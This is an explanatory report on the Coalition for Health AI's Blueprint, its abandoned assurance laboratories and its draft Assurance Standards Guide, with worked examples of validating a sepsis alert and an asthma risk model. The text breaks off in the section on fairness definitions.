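# CHAI's Blueprint for Trustworthy AI, Assurance Standards Guide and applied model card

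## The Coalition for Health AI, Nigam Shah's part in it and the rules around it

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a US non-profit that writes guidance on how to build, test, buy and monitor artificial intelligence (AI) tools for healthcare. Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine and of biomedical data science at Stanford University, is one of its co-founders. Its members include hospital systems, technology companies, insurers, startups and patient groups. CHAI published a short Blueprint in April 2023 and a much longer draft Assurance Standards Guide, with reporting checklists, in June 2024. Late in 2024 it added the applied model card, a brief standard form that describes one AI product in one health use. None of these documents is legally binding.

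### Founding, money and members

CHAI grew out of work at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centers for the federal government. Brian Anderson, a former family doctor and MITRE's chief digital health physician, spent 2020 organizing companies and hospitals to get donated plasma to Covid-19 patients. According to *The government can't ensure artificial intelligence is safe* (2025), a Politico article, Anderson then went to a mentor, John Halamka of the Mayo Clinic, with the idea of gathering academics and digital companies to write guidelines for medical AI. Government officials sat in on the meetings by invitation.

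Accounts differ on when CHAI began. Fierce Healthcare's early 2026 investigation, *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, says Anderson helped found it in 2021. Health IT Analytics' *Coalition for Health AI Releases Blueprint for Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* gives March 2022, and CHAI's own 2022 progress note says it launched "this spring". The founders were probably already at work in 2021 and went public in March 2022. CHAI relaunched as a non-profit corporation in March 2024, with Anderson as its first chief executive. He had hoped that MITRE would run the coalition, but MITRE declined because of possible conflicts with its duty to the government.

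Philanthropy and MITRE paid CHAI's early costs. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation funded the workshops behind the Blueprint, and Anderson has thanked MITRE for investing in CHAI's set-up. Since 2024, members have paid a larger share. The Politico article puts annual dues at $5,000 for small companies and up to $250,000 for large ones. Fierce Healthcare obtained an agreement under which founding health systems, including Duke, Mayo, Johns Hopkins and Stanford, pledged $1.25 million, but its article does not make clear whether each system owes that amount or all of them together. Some startups pay a share of revenue instead of a fee.

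When the Blueprint came out, CHAI (2023) counted just over 150 organizations, with Google, Microsoft, Mayo, Duke and Stanford Medicine among the founding members. By mid-March 2024, CHAI (2024) claimed more than 1,500 and named 24 founding partners: 20 non-profits, including Stanford Medicine, and four companies (Amazon, CVS Health, Google and Microsoft). CHAI's *Who we are* page now gives a count of nearly 3,000 organizations. About three quarters of the members are industry, and roughly a quarter of those are startups. The page also lists 218 health systems, 14% of which are academic medical centers.

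A slide deck by Orr-Ewing (2025), CHAI's director of strategy and policy, gives 5,000 "members", a number that probably includes individuals. In the spring of 2024 anyone interested could join, and CHAI had not yet introduced dues, so the early growth reflects curiosity at least as much as commitment. CHAI (2026) reported just over 1,000 active participants in its workgroups for 2025, which is a better measure of how many people do the work than the membership totals.

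CHAI began with close ties to the federal government but later lost them. Two federal officials, Micky Tripathi and Troy Tazbaz, joined its first board as non-voting liaisons, and both left in July 2024. Fierce Healthcare reported that Republican lawmakers had objected a few weeks earlier to large technology companies' role in the coalition. In October 2025, two senior Trump administration health officials published an op-ed in the Washington Examiner, *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, that accused the previous administration of handing a regulator's duties to a private party. Microsoft and Amazon then quit CHAI. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that no hospital or other care provider had done the same.

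### What Shah did and did not write

CHAI (2024) describes Shah as "co-founder and board member" in the release that announced its first board. He was still on the board in January 2025, according to the Politico article. His main job is at Stanford Health Care, the kind of organization that has to decide which AI tools to use. Stanford HAI's *Nigam Shah* page lists him as chief data scientist there.

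In the March 2024 release, Shah said that CHAI's mission required it to "look beyond just the AI models" and study the care workflows around them, the population the tools should benefit, and the social and cultural setting of their use. CHAI once hoped to establish independent testing bodies, called assurance laboratories, across the country. Shah told Politico that such a lab begins as a place and later releases parts of its work as software that hospitals could run themselves.

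CHAI's *Blueprint for Trustworthy AI Implementation Guidance and Assurance for Healthcare* (2023) credits institutions in its acknowledgements, and "Data Science Team, Stanford Medicine" is one of more than a dozen on the steering committee. CHAI's *Assurance Standards Guide* (2024) names the people in its principal writing team of five, its five workgroups and its panel of independent reviewers. Shah is not among them. The board he sat on received the second draft on 14 June 2024, and the board's comments went into the third. He could have influenced the text, but there is no record of what, if anything, he changed. The text of both documents is therefore CHAI's, and it would be a mistake to quote it as Shah's views.

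### Assurance, and the case of a sepsis alert

Assurance, which means gathering and checking evidence that an AI tool meets stated standards, is still needed. *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, December 2026) reported Anderson's view that the industry's biggest obstacle is a lack of proof that the tools work, rather than policy.

Suppose a hospital is thinking of buying a sepsis alert. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and delayed treatment can be fatal. The software reads each patient's electronic record and warns a nurse when the risk looks high. The vendor's brochure gives an accuracy figure, say an "area under the curve" of 0.85. This means that if you pick at random one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, 85% of the time the software will have given the first patient the higher score. The figure is a fair measure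 of how well the software ranks patients, but it is nearly useless for judging whether the hospital's own patients will do better with the alert on.

For example, suppose that, at the chosen threshold, the alert catches 80% of patients with sepsis and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. In a hospital where 8 patients in 100 have sepsis, 1,000 patients produce 64 true alerts and 92 false ones, so about two alerts in five are right. Where only 2 in 100 have sepsis, the same software produces 16 true alerts and 98 false ones, so only about one in seven is right. Nurses in the second hospital will soon learn to dismiss the warning, a problem known as alert fatigue, which CHAI discusses in the Blueprint.

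An alert that fires an hour after a doctor has ordered antibiotics can still count as a correct prediction in the vendor's study, even though it comes too late to help. CHAI points out that a tool can be less reliable when laboratory instruments, software versions or the mix of patients differ from those it was built on, and that a group with too few patients in the training data may get predictions that no one has properly checked. The fair comparison is with what the hospital already does. If its nurses catch most sepsis early without software, even a very good alert can add little.

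So the hospital has to do some of the testing itself. It can run the alert on its own records for a few weeks without sending warnings to the wards, and count how many would have fired per shift, how far ahead of treatment they came, and whether they worked equally well for different groups of patients. This is local validation, which means testing a tool on the data and workflow of the place that will use it. Next would come a pilot with nurses and, if that went well, monitoring for as long as the alert stays on. The developer, the team that built the tool, can supply the facts about training data and design, but only the implementer, here the hospital, can find out most of the rest. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that one large, well-funded health system was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. A small rural hospital can't spend anything close to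 that, which is much of the argument for shared guidance and outside testing.

### NIST, ONC and the FDA

Three federal agencies shape the ground on which CHAI works, and only two of them can compel anyone to do anything.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, is the one that cannot. Its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 is voluntary and covers AI in every industry. The framework divides risk management into four functions. Mapping means setting out the context, including what the system is for and whom it could affect. Measuring means assessing and tracking the risks, with numbers where possible. Managing means putting people and money toward those risks. Governing means setting the policies and responsibilities that coordinate the other three. For the sepsis alert, mapping would include writing down which nurse receives the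 warning and what she should do next; measuring would include the silent trial; managing would cover the decision to raise the threshold or switch the alert off; and governing would settle who has the authority to make that decision.

NIST also names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should be:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
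- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

CHAI based the principles of its Blueprint on this list, and the Guide also cites NIST's work. The framework has no pass mark, so a hospital that follows it fully still has to decide how many false alarms to accept.

ONC, the health IT office of the Department of Health and Human Services, certifies electronic health record software. This gives it some authority over AI because many predictive tools run inside that software, but it does not test whether a tool such as a sepsis alert works. ONC's HTI-1 rule, finalized in December 2023, required developers of certified software to disclose facts about the predictive tools in it. HTI-5, finalized in October 2026, removes that requirement.

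The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines evidence of that kind, but only for software that counts as a medical device, which broadly means software whose maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Much of what a hospital runs does not meet that definition. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded several kinds of software from it, including administrative software and some decision support that lets a clinician check the basis of each recommendation. Discoveries in Health Policy (2025), a commentator's blog, lists billing, documentation, triage and care coordination as areas the FDA does not directly oversee. Triage may not belong on that list, because software that sorts medical scans by urgency counts as a device. The sepsis alert is a borderline case that depends on what the vendor claims for it and whether a clinician can see why it fired.

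Staffing is also part of the explanation. Robert Califf, who led the FDA under President Biden, said that the agency could not monitor all advanced AI tools without doubling its staff, and the Politico article reported that it was leaving many new ones, including chatbots, entirely unregulated. A larger staff would not close the whole gap, because an FDA reviewer can judge a product on the evidence its maker submits, but not how it will perform on a particular ward with that ward's patients and staffing. CHAI wrote its guidance for situations the FDA does not cover, where a hospital may be the only one checking a tool. Anderson has said that CHAI does not set standards, which is true in the legal sense, though the title *Assurance Standards Guide* suggests otherwise.

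### The documents and their status in December 2026

- 4 April 2023: the Blueprint, version 1.0, 24 pages. Final, after a first draft that CHAI posted for comment in October 2022. CHAI calls it a "living document".
- 26 June 2024: the Assurance Standards Guide, version 0.3, with its companion, the Assurance Reporting Checklist. Draft for public comment. Its version table has "TBD" in place of a date for the final version 1.0.
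- Late 2024: the applied model card. In use. CHAI keeps the card's details and examples in an online registry, for which Becker's Hospital Review's *12 health systems back AI ‘nutrition labels’* listed Cleveland Clinic, Duke Health and Kaiser Permanente among the early supporters.

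## The 2023 Blueprint and its plan for independent testing laboratories

During the pandemic, researchers published hundreds of AI models for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting how sick a patient would become. The Blueprint opens by citing two reviews of these models as evidence that healthcare needed common standards. According to CHAI's summary, one review assessed 415 models that used chest X-rays and CT scans and found that none met its intended purpose. The other rated all 232 models it covered at high or unclear risk of bias, meaning that flaws in how researchers built or tested a model may have made it look better than it was.

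CHAI reported the general finding of the first review correctly but gave the wrong number. The reviewers, a team led by the University of Cambridge, found 2,212 papers, kept 415 after an initial screening and included 62 after a quality check. They judged none of the 62 models to be of potential clinical use. Most of the 415 papers failed the quality check, many because they left out basic facts about how the model was trained or chosen. The remaining papers also had serious flaws. Several data sets used scans of children as the examples without COVID-19 and scans of adults as the examples with it, so a model could score well by telling children from adults. In 48 of the 62 papers, researchers tested the model only on data from the same source they had used to build it.

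The summary of the second review was accurate but out of date, because the figure of 232 comes from a version whose literature search ended in July 2020. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues kept updating the review, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (2020), and the journal accepted the last version nine months before the Blueprint appeared. By then they had narrowed the review to models that predict the course of the disease. Of 606 such models and retests of models, they rated 29 at low risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 545 at high risk, which is still a poor record but no longer a uniformly poor one.

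The final update also contains better evidence for CHAI's case than the figure CHAI quoted. It reports each model's C index, which, like the area under the curve, measures how well a model ranks patients. Among studies at low risk of bias, the index ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 in those that developed a new model and from 0.56 to 0.78 in those that tested an existing model on outside data. The two ranges cover different models, so the gap between them doesn't reliably show how much performance declines on outside data. But some models scored close to 0.5, which is no better than chance. Both reviews covered research papers, not products that hospitals had bought, so they are indirect evidence about most of what CHAI wanted to regulate by consensus.

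### "Useful" and the seven characteristics

CHAI kept the names of NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and explained what each would mean in a hospital.

| NIST's characteristic | What CHAI added for healthcare |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Consistent results across hospitals and units; pooled reports of rare failures; a plan, made in advance, for what to do when monitoring raises an alarm |
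| Safe | Outcomes no worse than the status quo; a warning about automation bias, the uncritical acceptance of a computer's suggestion |
| Accountable and transparent | A traceable path from the choice of data to the final output, with different information for technical and lay readers |
| Explainable and interpretable | Explanations that help a doctor question the result for the patient at hand |
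| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Checks before and after deployment; attention to groups with too little data, with American Samoan patients as the example |
| Secure and resilient | Safe, gradual loss of function when something breaks |
| Privacy-enhanced | Existing health privacy law, chiefly the US statute HIPAA |

CHAI's main change was to put a new principle, "useful", ahead of the others and move "valid and reliable" inside it, alongside three qualities that CHAI added. A tool is testable if people at every level, from a national regulator to a single ward, can verify that it meets the standards. It is usable if the people who work with its output find it effective, efficient and satisfying. CHAI noted that explanations can make a tool less usable. A tool is beneficial if it improves its intended outcomes after subtracting the harm it does.

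Benefit is the hardest of these to show. CHAI wanted hospitals to measure it against their current practice, but acknowledged that current practice may be hard to define. It called randomized trials the preferred standard for new clinical interventions, but argued that these trials, designed for drugs and devices, do not always suit algorithms. It proposed a series of evaluations before any study of patient outcomes, but did not say how much evidence would be enough at each stage.

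The idea of usefulness came at least partly from Shah's research group. When CHAI introduces the word, it cites only one paper, published a month earlier by Wornow, Gyang Ross, Callahan and Shah. The paper describes APLUS, a software library that simulates how useful a machine learning model would be in practice. CHAI later recommends that hospitals simulate several days of care with a model before they adopt it. The reference for that sentence leads to an FDA page on AI in medical devices, which is probably a numbering error, since the description fits APLUS far better. CHAI also cites MINIMAR, a 2020 standard by Shah and three others for the minimum information to report about a medical AI model, but only in a list of existing reporting standards.

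An invented example shows why simulation matters. A model flags 50 patients a day, of whom 20 will deteriorate, and the staff have time to see 10. If they choose at random, they will reach 10 × 20/50 = 4 of the 20 on average. If the developer improves the model so that it flags only 40 patients, including the same 20, the staff will reach 5. If the hospital instead keeps the old model and finds time for 15 visits, they will reach 6. Seeing the highest-risk patients first could work better than either change, but only if the model's scores distinguish the 20 from the other 30. Even then, some of those patients will get worse regardless of what the staff do. Accuracy alone therefore does not determine whether the model is worth having, and two hospitals with different staffing can reasonably reach different decisions about the same software.

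### The laboratories CHAI proposed

To put the principles into practice, CHAI proposed assurance laboratories that would evaluate tools and procedures submitted by developers and health systems. CHAI had small and rural hospitals in mind, and argued that patients' access to trustworthy AI should not depend on where they live. The laboratories would also give advice. They would first help a hospital work out what a tool was worth to it, because many hospitals lose money and CHAI thought governance rules would not persuade their executives.

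CHAI compared its proposed public registry to ClinicalTrials.gov, the federal database of clinical trials. Patients could look up the tools in use at their hospital, and doctors could check whether an algorithm was likely to work for a particular patient. CHAI also wanted shared test environments, or "sandboxes", where a developer could run a model on hospital data without the hospital handing over its data or the developer handing over its code. Standard tick-box legal agreements would save the months that lawyers spend negotiating each exchange. CHAI required laboratories to be free of conflicts of interest and to set minimum standards instead of favoring particular products, but it gave no rules on who could own or fund a laboratory.

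The registry would not have been fully public either. CHAI allowed for some performance figures, especially early ones, to be visible only to certain users. Restricting access might have persuaded companies to take part, but those are the figures a cautious buyer would most want to see.

Shah's own contribution is much easier to identify in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024), which turned the idea into a proposal for a national network. The medical journal JAMA published it online in December 2023. Shah was first author and Anderson last, and their co-authors included two serving federal officials, Troy Tazbaz of the FDA and Micky Tripathi, who headed ONC.

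Shah and colleagues argued in JAMA that guidance existed but few people applied it. They had counted more than 200 recommendations for reporting on models, but wrote that the country had no public mechanism for objectively judging, over time, what happens when clinicians use an AI model. Existing trials used different criteria, which made algorithms hard to compare. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Calls for Development of Assurance*, they wanted the same rigor for tools outside FDA oversight, such as billing and scheduling software.

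Halamka and Cerrato (2024), in *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?*, listed what the network would do:

- evaluate a model's technical performance and potential for bias
- check its performance in subgroups of patients
- study its usability with real users
- simulate the consequences of acting on its output, given a hospital's policies and staff capacity
- monitor it after deployment

The simulation is a rigorous version of the calculation for the hypothetical ward. It depends more than the other items on facts about the individual hospital, so it was poorly suited to a national network.

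Shah and colleagues considered other arrangements, including laboratories run by the government, by companies or by each hospital. Applied Clinical Trials reported that they favored starting with a few laboratories trying different approaches. But soon after becoming CHAI's chief executive in 2024, Anderson expected about 30 to be running that year, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*.

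### Objections and replies

Much of the opposition concerned who would do the testing. According to Duke University's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit*, CHAI planned to put laboratories at member institutions such as Duke, Mayo and Stanford. These institutions develop AI tools themselves, so a startup might have to hand its product and trade secrets to a competitor. The venture capital firm a16z argued that Google, Microsoft and Mayo had too much influence over CHAI's leadership, and that the plan would let large companies control which products reached the market.

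Anderson responded in Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024) that laboratories must not have "commercial entanglements with the vendor" they were testing. This would stop a laboratory from favoring a business partner but not from being hard on a rival, because rivals have no commercial tie to each other. CHAI had not settled the matter by October 2024, when about 80 people from member organizations met in Las Vegas to discuss the laboratories. Fierce Healthcare reported that they were still asking how a laboratory would disclose its conflicts, who its customers were and who would pay.

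In a June 2024 letter to the FDA, Republican members of Congress asked how the laboratories' work would differ from the agency's own power to approve medical devices. They also warned against "outsourcing FDA equities" (its responsibilities) to a body that did not guarantee small businesses a place in its governance. Tazbaz and Tripathi left CHAI's board the next month. Tripathi said he left because of his new post as the health department's chief AI officer, and the FDA said it no longer needed to take part at that level. The timing suggests that the letter contributed to the departures, though neither Tripathi nor the FDA mentioned it in their explanations.

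The Biden administration kept promoting the idea without them on the board. In September 2024 Andrea Palm, the deputy health secretary, announced that the administration would launch a national network of laboratories. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare at the time that he did not know what the announcement meant, which suggests that the department and the coalition were not working closely together. The department's AI plan of January 2025 cited the JAMA proposal and raised the possibility of new rules to support public-private testing.

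The next administration ended that support. In the October 2025 op-ed, Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, and Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, wrote that CHAI's ties to the previous administration made it "incapable of impartial regulatory guidance", and promised not to make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, called CHAI a "cartel" on social media. Anderson was surprised because he had met several of the department's agencies that year and attended a White House event on AI in July. He replied that CHAI spoke to the government when asked and did not want to be a gatekeeper.

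O'Neill and Makary overstated their case, because Tazbaz and Tripathi had no vote on the board and had left 15 months earlier. But the JAMA paper gave the suspicion a basis, because in it two regulators had endorsed a network that would offer, among other things, "services supporting federal regulation". CHAI had no regulatory power, but it would have had more trouble denying that its founders had ever wanted the laboratories to have an official role.

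The lawmakers worried about the cost to small companies, while the Paragon Health Institute worried about the cost to buyers. In a paper on whether medical AI works beyond the data it learned from, the institute warned that fees for third-party certification could divide rich health systems from rural ones that could not afford them. CHAI had hoped the laboratories would reduce that inequality. A shared test could be cheaper than 50 hospitals each running their own, but only if it were funded in a way that small hospitals and startups could afford, and CHAI's members had not agreed on how to do that.

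The most damaging objection was a technical one, that a central test can't replace local validation. CHAI had conceded this in the Blueprint, writing that validation "should be done locally", or at least under local conditions. Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint* nevertheless reported that CHAI preferred testing on a larger, more national scale. Halamka and Cerrato argued that a network that ignored local needs would approve algorithms that then fell short, but that leaving each hospital to build its own laboratory would put small hospitals at a disadvantage.

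Central testing is still useful because a laboratory with varied data can catch a model that fails for some groups of patients before any hospital buys it. It would have removed bad products from the list, but hospitals would still have had to validate the remaining ones locally.

### From laboratories to state test environments

CHAI never built the network. In late 2024 Anderson promised two laboratories by the end of the year and said that at least 32 companies had expressed interest in using their technology to validate AI tools. CHAI came closest in May 2025, when it certified a partnership between BeeKeeperAI and two medical schools, Mount Sinai's Icahn School in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta. The schools supplied patient records with identifying details removed, and vendors could run their heart failure models on them inside BeeKeeperAI's secure system. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI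 collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* pointed out that the service could not provide local validation for health systems.

In June 2025 CHAI added four companies, Signal1, LensAI, ALIGNMT AI and Ferrum, and called all five "assurance resource providers". The four sold software that helps a hospital manage and monitor the AI it already has, rather than providing an outside evaluation of a product. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that the change was one of "naming conventions", and told members that month that the laboratories were "not dead". He later said the laboratories had collapsed around the start of 2025 and called the idea a misstep. He said CHAI had assumed that doctors and nurses would most want tests before a purchase, but they turned out to want monitoring afterward.

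That explanation is plausible given what large hospitals were spending on oversight, but it conveniently leaves out the unanswered questions about money and conflicts of interest. In February 2026 CHAI told the providers to stop describing themselves as CHAI-certified and made the scheme part of a broader "Partner Program". Others have taken up parts of the original plan on a smaller scale. For example, the American Heart Association is working with Dandelion Health on a laboratory to test AI that predicts heart disease and related conditions.

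CHAI has since looked for other places to gather evidence. In July 2026, it began a program to help public health agencies evaluate and adopt generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI* (2026). Anderson has also begun to advocate regulatory sandboxes, which are legal arrangements that let a company offer a product to real customers while the state relaxes some of its rules. They differ from the sandbox in CHAI's Blueprint, which was a computer system for testing models on data. Fierce Healthcare's *Health AI leaders split on utility of AI regulatory sandboxes* reported Anderson's support for the SANDBOX Act, Senator Ted Cruz's bill to create a federal regulatory sandbox.

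States have moved first. Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief Process* lists the relief companies can get, including exemptions from some rules, a cap on penalties and "cure periods", which give them time to correct violations. One participant, Doctronic, uses AI to help renew existing prescriptions. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported that a licensed practitioner had to authorize every request in the pilot's initial phase. Even so, in April 2026 the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the pilot, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. Utah continued anyway, and *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) described new pilots that October in areas such as acne care and physical therapy after childbirth.

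Sandboxes appeal to CHAI because they can produce evidence of what patients and staff do when the tool is running, which a laboratory working from stored records can't. The outside evaluators in Utah also restore some of the independence that CHAI had wanted. The drawback is that each state makes its own rules. By the end of July 2026, 22 states had passed a total of 33 laws on health AI, and Anderson told Tanner that companies facing 50 sets of requirements might decide that small states were "not worth it". CHAI is working with states to make the rules more consistent, and Anderson still hopes for a federal framework.

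No one has settled how well a tool must perform to pass. Anderson asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for a sepsis algorithm in a state trial, and said that nobody knew. Answering the question requires a better measure than accuracy, because in a hospital where 2 patients in 100 have sepsis, an alert that never fired would be 98% accurate.

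## The 2024 Assurance Standards Guide and its checklists

In the Blueprint, CHAI described trustworthy AI but gave few instructions for building or buying it. The Assurance Standards Guide was its attempt to supply them. In April 2023, the month the Blueprint came out, CHAI set up five workgroups that met weekly, each responsible for part of what became the Guide's five principles:

- Usefulness, usability and efficacy: the tool brings a specific benefit, and the staff can work with it.
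- Fairness and equity: it serves different groups equally well and does not widen gaps in health.
- Safety and reliability: it does not endanger people, and there is a backup for when it fails.
- Transparency, intelligibility and accountability: people can find out what it does, why it gave a result and who answers for harm.
- Security and privacy: it protects data from intruders and from uses the patient would not expect.

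The workgroups included clinicians, data scientists, ethicists, patient advocates, civil servants and company staff. They drafted recommendations and surveyed CHAI's wider membership on them. According to CHAI's *Assurance Reporting Checklist (ARC) for Trustworthy Health AI* (2024), an item went into the Guide if at least half of the respondents rated it "extremely important", or if a second round of discussion led to the same conclusion. ONC and the health department commented on a draft before the public saw it.

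This process shows what CHAI's members considered important, but not what has been shown to help patients. The guide cites published research for many of its recommendations, but for several the only reference is "CHAI Workgroup Discussions (Apr-Dec 2023)". One of these is the advice to test a tool's safety and performance locally even when it has done well elsewhere. There was better evidence for that advice, including an outside test that CHAI cites in another chapter. In that test, a widely used commercial sepsis model did much worse than its developer had reported.

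The first principle shows Shah's influence. CHAI writes that a tool's usefulness depends partly on what it costs to deploy and whether staff have the capacity to act on its output, and cites a 2020 paper by Keith Morse, Steven Bagley and Shah. Morse was in the usefulness workgroup, and Alison Callahan, who wrote the APLUS paper with Shah, was one of the Guide's five main writers.

### An asthma model in six stages

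CHAI divides the life of an AI tool into six stages: (1) define the problem, (2) design, (3) engineer, (4) assess, (5) pilot, and (6) deploy and monitor. A team can go back to an earlier stage if something goes wrong. At checkpoints after stages 1, 4, 5 and 6, someone reviews the evidence before the work continues.

The most detailed of the Guide's six example uses is a tool for children with asthma. It uses logistic regression, a standard formula that turns facts about a patient into a probability, to estimate the chance that a child aged 6 to 17 will have an asthma attack in the next 12 months. Separate software reads the child's notes once a day and picks out about 20 relevant facts. When a clinician opens the record before an appointment, the tool shows a summary, a risk rating of high or low, and a list of possible actions, such as an allergy test or a change of medication.

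In the **Define** stage, the hospital has to describe the problem, which here is that the facts a clinician needs are scattered across a long record. It then decides whether to build a tool, buy one, develop one with a partner, or do without AI. CHAI wants teams to take the last option seriously, and complains that healthcare is "riddled with 'solutions' in search of problems".

**Design.** The team plans how the tool will fit into the clinic's work and sets the threshold for a "high" rating. CHAI recommends a formal calculation that weighs the benefits and drawbacks of acting. Suppose extra treatment does 4 units of good for a child who would otherwise have an attack and 1 unit of harm for a child who would not. If the child's risk is p, treatment is worthwhile on average when 4p > 1 − p, or when p is above 20%. CHAI's own example does not seem to follow this recommendation, because it gives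 only "discussions with clinicians" as the source of the threshold and does not include the number.

**Engineer.** The developers trained the model on 1,889 patients from one organization's asthma registry. For each child, they used only notes from more than 12 months before the latest visit to predict what happened in those 12 months. A child with less than a year of notes would have had none the model could use. Some of these children may have recently moved, or have families who struggle to get to appointments. CHAI advises teams to check at this stage whether data is missing more often for some groups, which would be worth doing here.

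**Assess.** If the hospital bought the tool, it checks the installation and tests the tool on local data. A silent evaluation follows, in which clinicians do not see the output, as in the silent trial of the sepsis alert. This is the best time to measure accuracy, because once clinicians can see the ratings, they may treat the high-risk children and prevent the attacks the model predicted, which would make a good model look wrong.

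A silent evaluation is much easier for a sepsis alert than for the asthma model, because the outcome of sepsis is known within days. A month-long silent evaluation could show whether the asthma model receives its data on time and how many children it rates as high risk, but the hospital would have to wait a year or use old records to learn which of them had attacks. CHAI does not say how long a silent evaluation should last.

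In the pilot stage, a few clinicians begin to use the tool with patients. CHAI suggests randomized designs, including the stepped wedge, in which clinics start on different dates so that those still waiting can serve as a comparison. The pilot is the hospital's first chance to find out whether the tool reduces attacks as well as predicting them.

**Deploy and monitor.** The hospital extends the tool to all eligible patients and audits it regularly, perhaps quarterly or yearly, to decide whether to keep it, change it or switch it off. CHAI lets the hospital choose the thresholds for that decision, which it should already have set during the assessment.

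CHAI says that the asthma tool shortens the time clinicians spend reviewing records, but does not say by how much. Its profile of the tool also doesn't report the model's accuracy or its effect on asthma attacks. The example shows what a team should do at each stage, but it can't show that doing all of this leads to a better tool.

The stages fit generative AI less well. In another of CHAI's examples, a language model answers a clinician's questions about a patient's record, and CHAI acknowledges that it is hard to set specific goals for such a general tool. CHAI considers invented answers a fairly easy problem because the system links each answer to its source note. It is more worried about omissions, such as a severe allergy that the system fails to find. CHAI is probably right that omissions are worse, since the links don't help a clinician notice a missing fact. But the links only protect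 against invented answers if clinicians open them, and CHAI warns elsewhere in the Guide that they may not.

### The four checklists

Each checkpoint has its own checklist. The first covers planning, and the other three are for checking whether the tool is ready for a pilot, ready for full use, and still working. The last is repeated for as long as the tool is running. A "Reporter" collects evidence from the relevant experts, and a "Reviewer" decides whether each criterion is met. The Reviewer can be an executive at the same organization. CHAI says there would "ideally" be an independent outside review as well.

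| Checkpoint | Criterion, in CHAI's words | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | "Have independent quality reviewers and auditors been identified" | Names, and an agreed way for them to report |
| Planning | "Has the clinical validation success rate been measured against medical criteria?" | Test results, with the medical standard used to judge them |
| Planning | "Can the vendor provide documentation of bias evaluation steps taken, metrics, and outcomes" | The vendor's tests, set against the hospital's own definition of fairness |
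| Before the pilot | Outcomes "systematically compared for equity across all relevant socio-demographic subgroups" | Results for each group, with a link to the data |

The Reporter also grades clinical risk from I to IV, using a grid from an international forum of medical device regulators. The grade depends on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software influences the decision. For a serious condition, software that "informs" care is level I and software that "drives" it is level II. The asthma tool could therefore get either grade, depending on how the team describes the rating's role.

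Some of the questions do not work well as criteria. One on the planning list is whether the tool will lead to better outcomes than current care, which nobody can know before the pilot. Another is whether ignoring particular groups of patients could cause harm. The answer is nearly always yes, but that does not mean the hospital has met a standard.

CHAI's sample entry for the last criterion in the table has a more serious problem. The Reporter writes that emergency room admissions have fallen overall since the tool came into use, but that Black patients have more of them after discharge than other patients at the same risk threshold. The Reviewer marks the criterion "Partial" and asks how the team chose the threshold. The question is sensible, but the entry belongs to the checkpoint before the pilot, when there should be no results from use. The criterion also covers only whether the team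 will compare the groups, so a team that found a large gap and did nothing about it could still argue for a "yes".

CHAI would reply that the checklist is in spirit "not a binary pass-fail assessment" and is meant to give reviewers the evidence for a decision.

That is reasonable for a draft, and CHAI says it does not expect every standard to be feasible yet. But it means two reviewers could see the same gap between groups and make opposite decisions, even if both completed the form properly.

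### What CHAI took from NIST, and what it left unmarked

CHAI relied on NIST most heavily for the security and privacy principle. Every recommendation under it cites at least one of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, Cybersecurity Framework and Privacy Framework. The last two are voluntary lists of results an organization should aim for, such as controlling who has access to data or having a plan for an attack.

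In an appendix, CHAI ranks these results by their importance to healthcare AI, based on sessions its privacy and security workgroup held between June and September 2023. The appendix uses version 1.1 of the Cybersecurity Framework, which was current at the time, while the main text cites version 2.0, released in February 2024.

The appendix explains why a hospital needs both frameworks. Stealing genetic data is a security failure, but a company that holds the data lawfully can still cause a privacy failure by using it for a non-medical purpose the patient never agreed to. AI adds another risk, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct patient records from a trained model. Hospitals can reduce this risk by each training a shared model on their own data and exchanging only the model updates, but CHAI notes that these updates can also leak information.

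CHAI took mainly definitions from NIST's AI framework, and it did not copy all of them accurately. NIST uses "explainability" for how a system reached a decision and "interpretability" for why it reached that decision and what the result means to the user. CHAI cites NIST for both terms but assigns the "why" to explainability. A hospital and a vendor could therefore use the same word in a contract and expect different things. CHAI also organized the Guide by its own six stages instead of NIST's four functions, which probably makes it easier for a project team to follow.

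Other parts of the Guide restate the law, but CHAI acknowledges in an opening note that it has not marked which practices existing regulations already cover. HIPAA compliance, for example, appears in the same kind of list as advice to collect user feedback. A large hospital has lawyers to tell legal requirements from advice, but a small one could miss a requirement while spending its limited time on an optional step.

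### A definition of fairness that no tool can meet

CHAI writes that fair AI tools "require" parity, calibration and anti-classification. Parity means that common performance measures are equal across protected groups. CHAI defines calibration as outcomes being "independent of protected characteristics" such as race and gender. Anti-classification means that the tool does not explicitly use those characteristics to make decisions.

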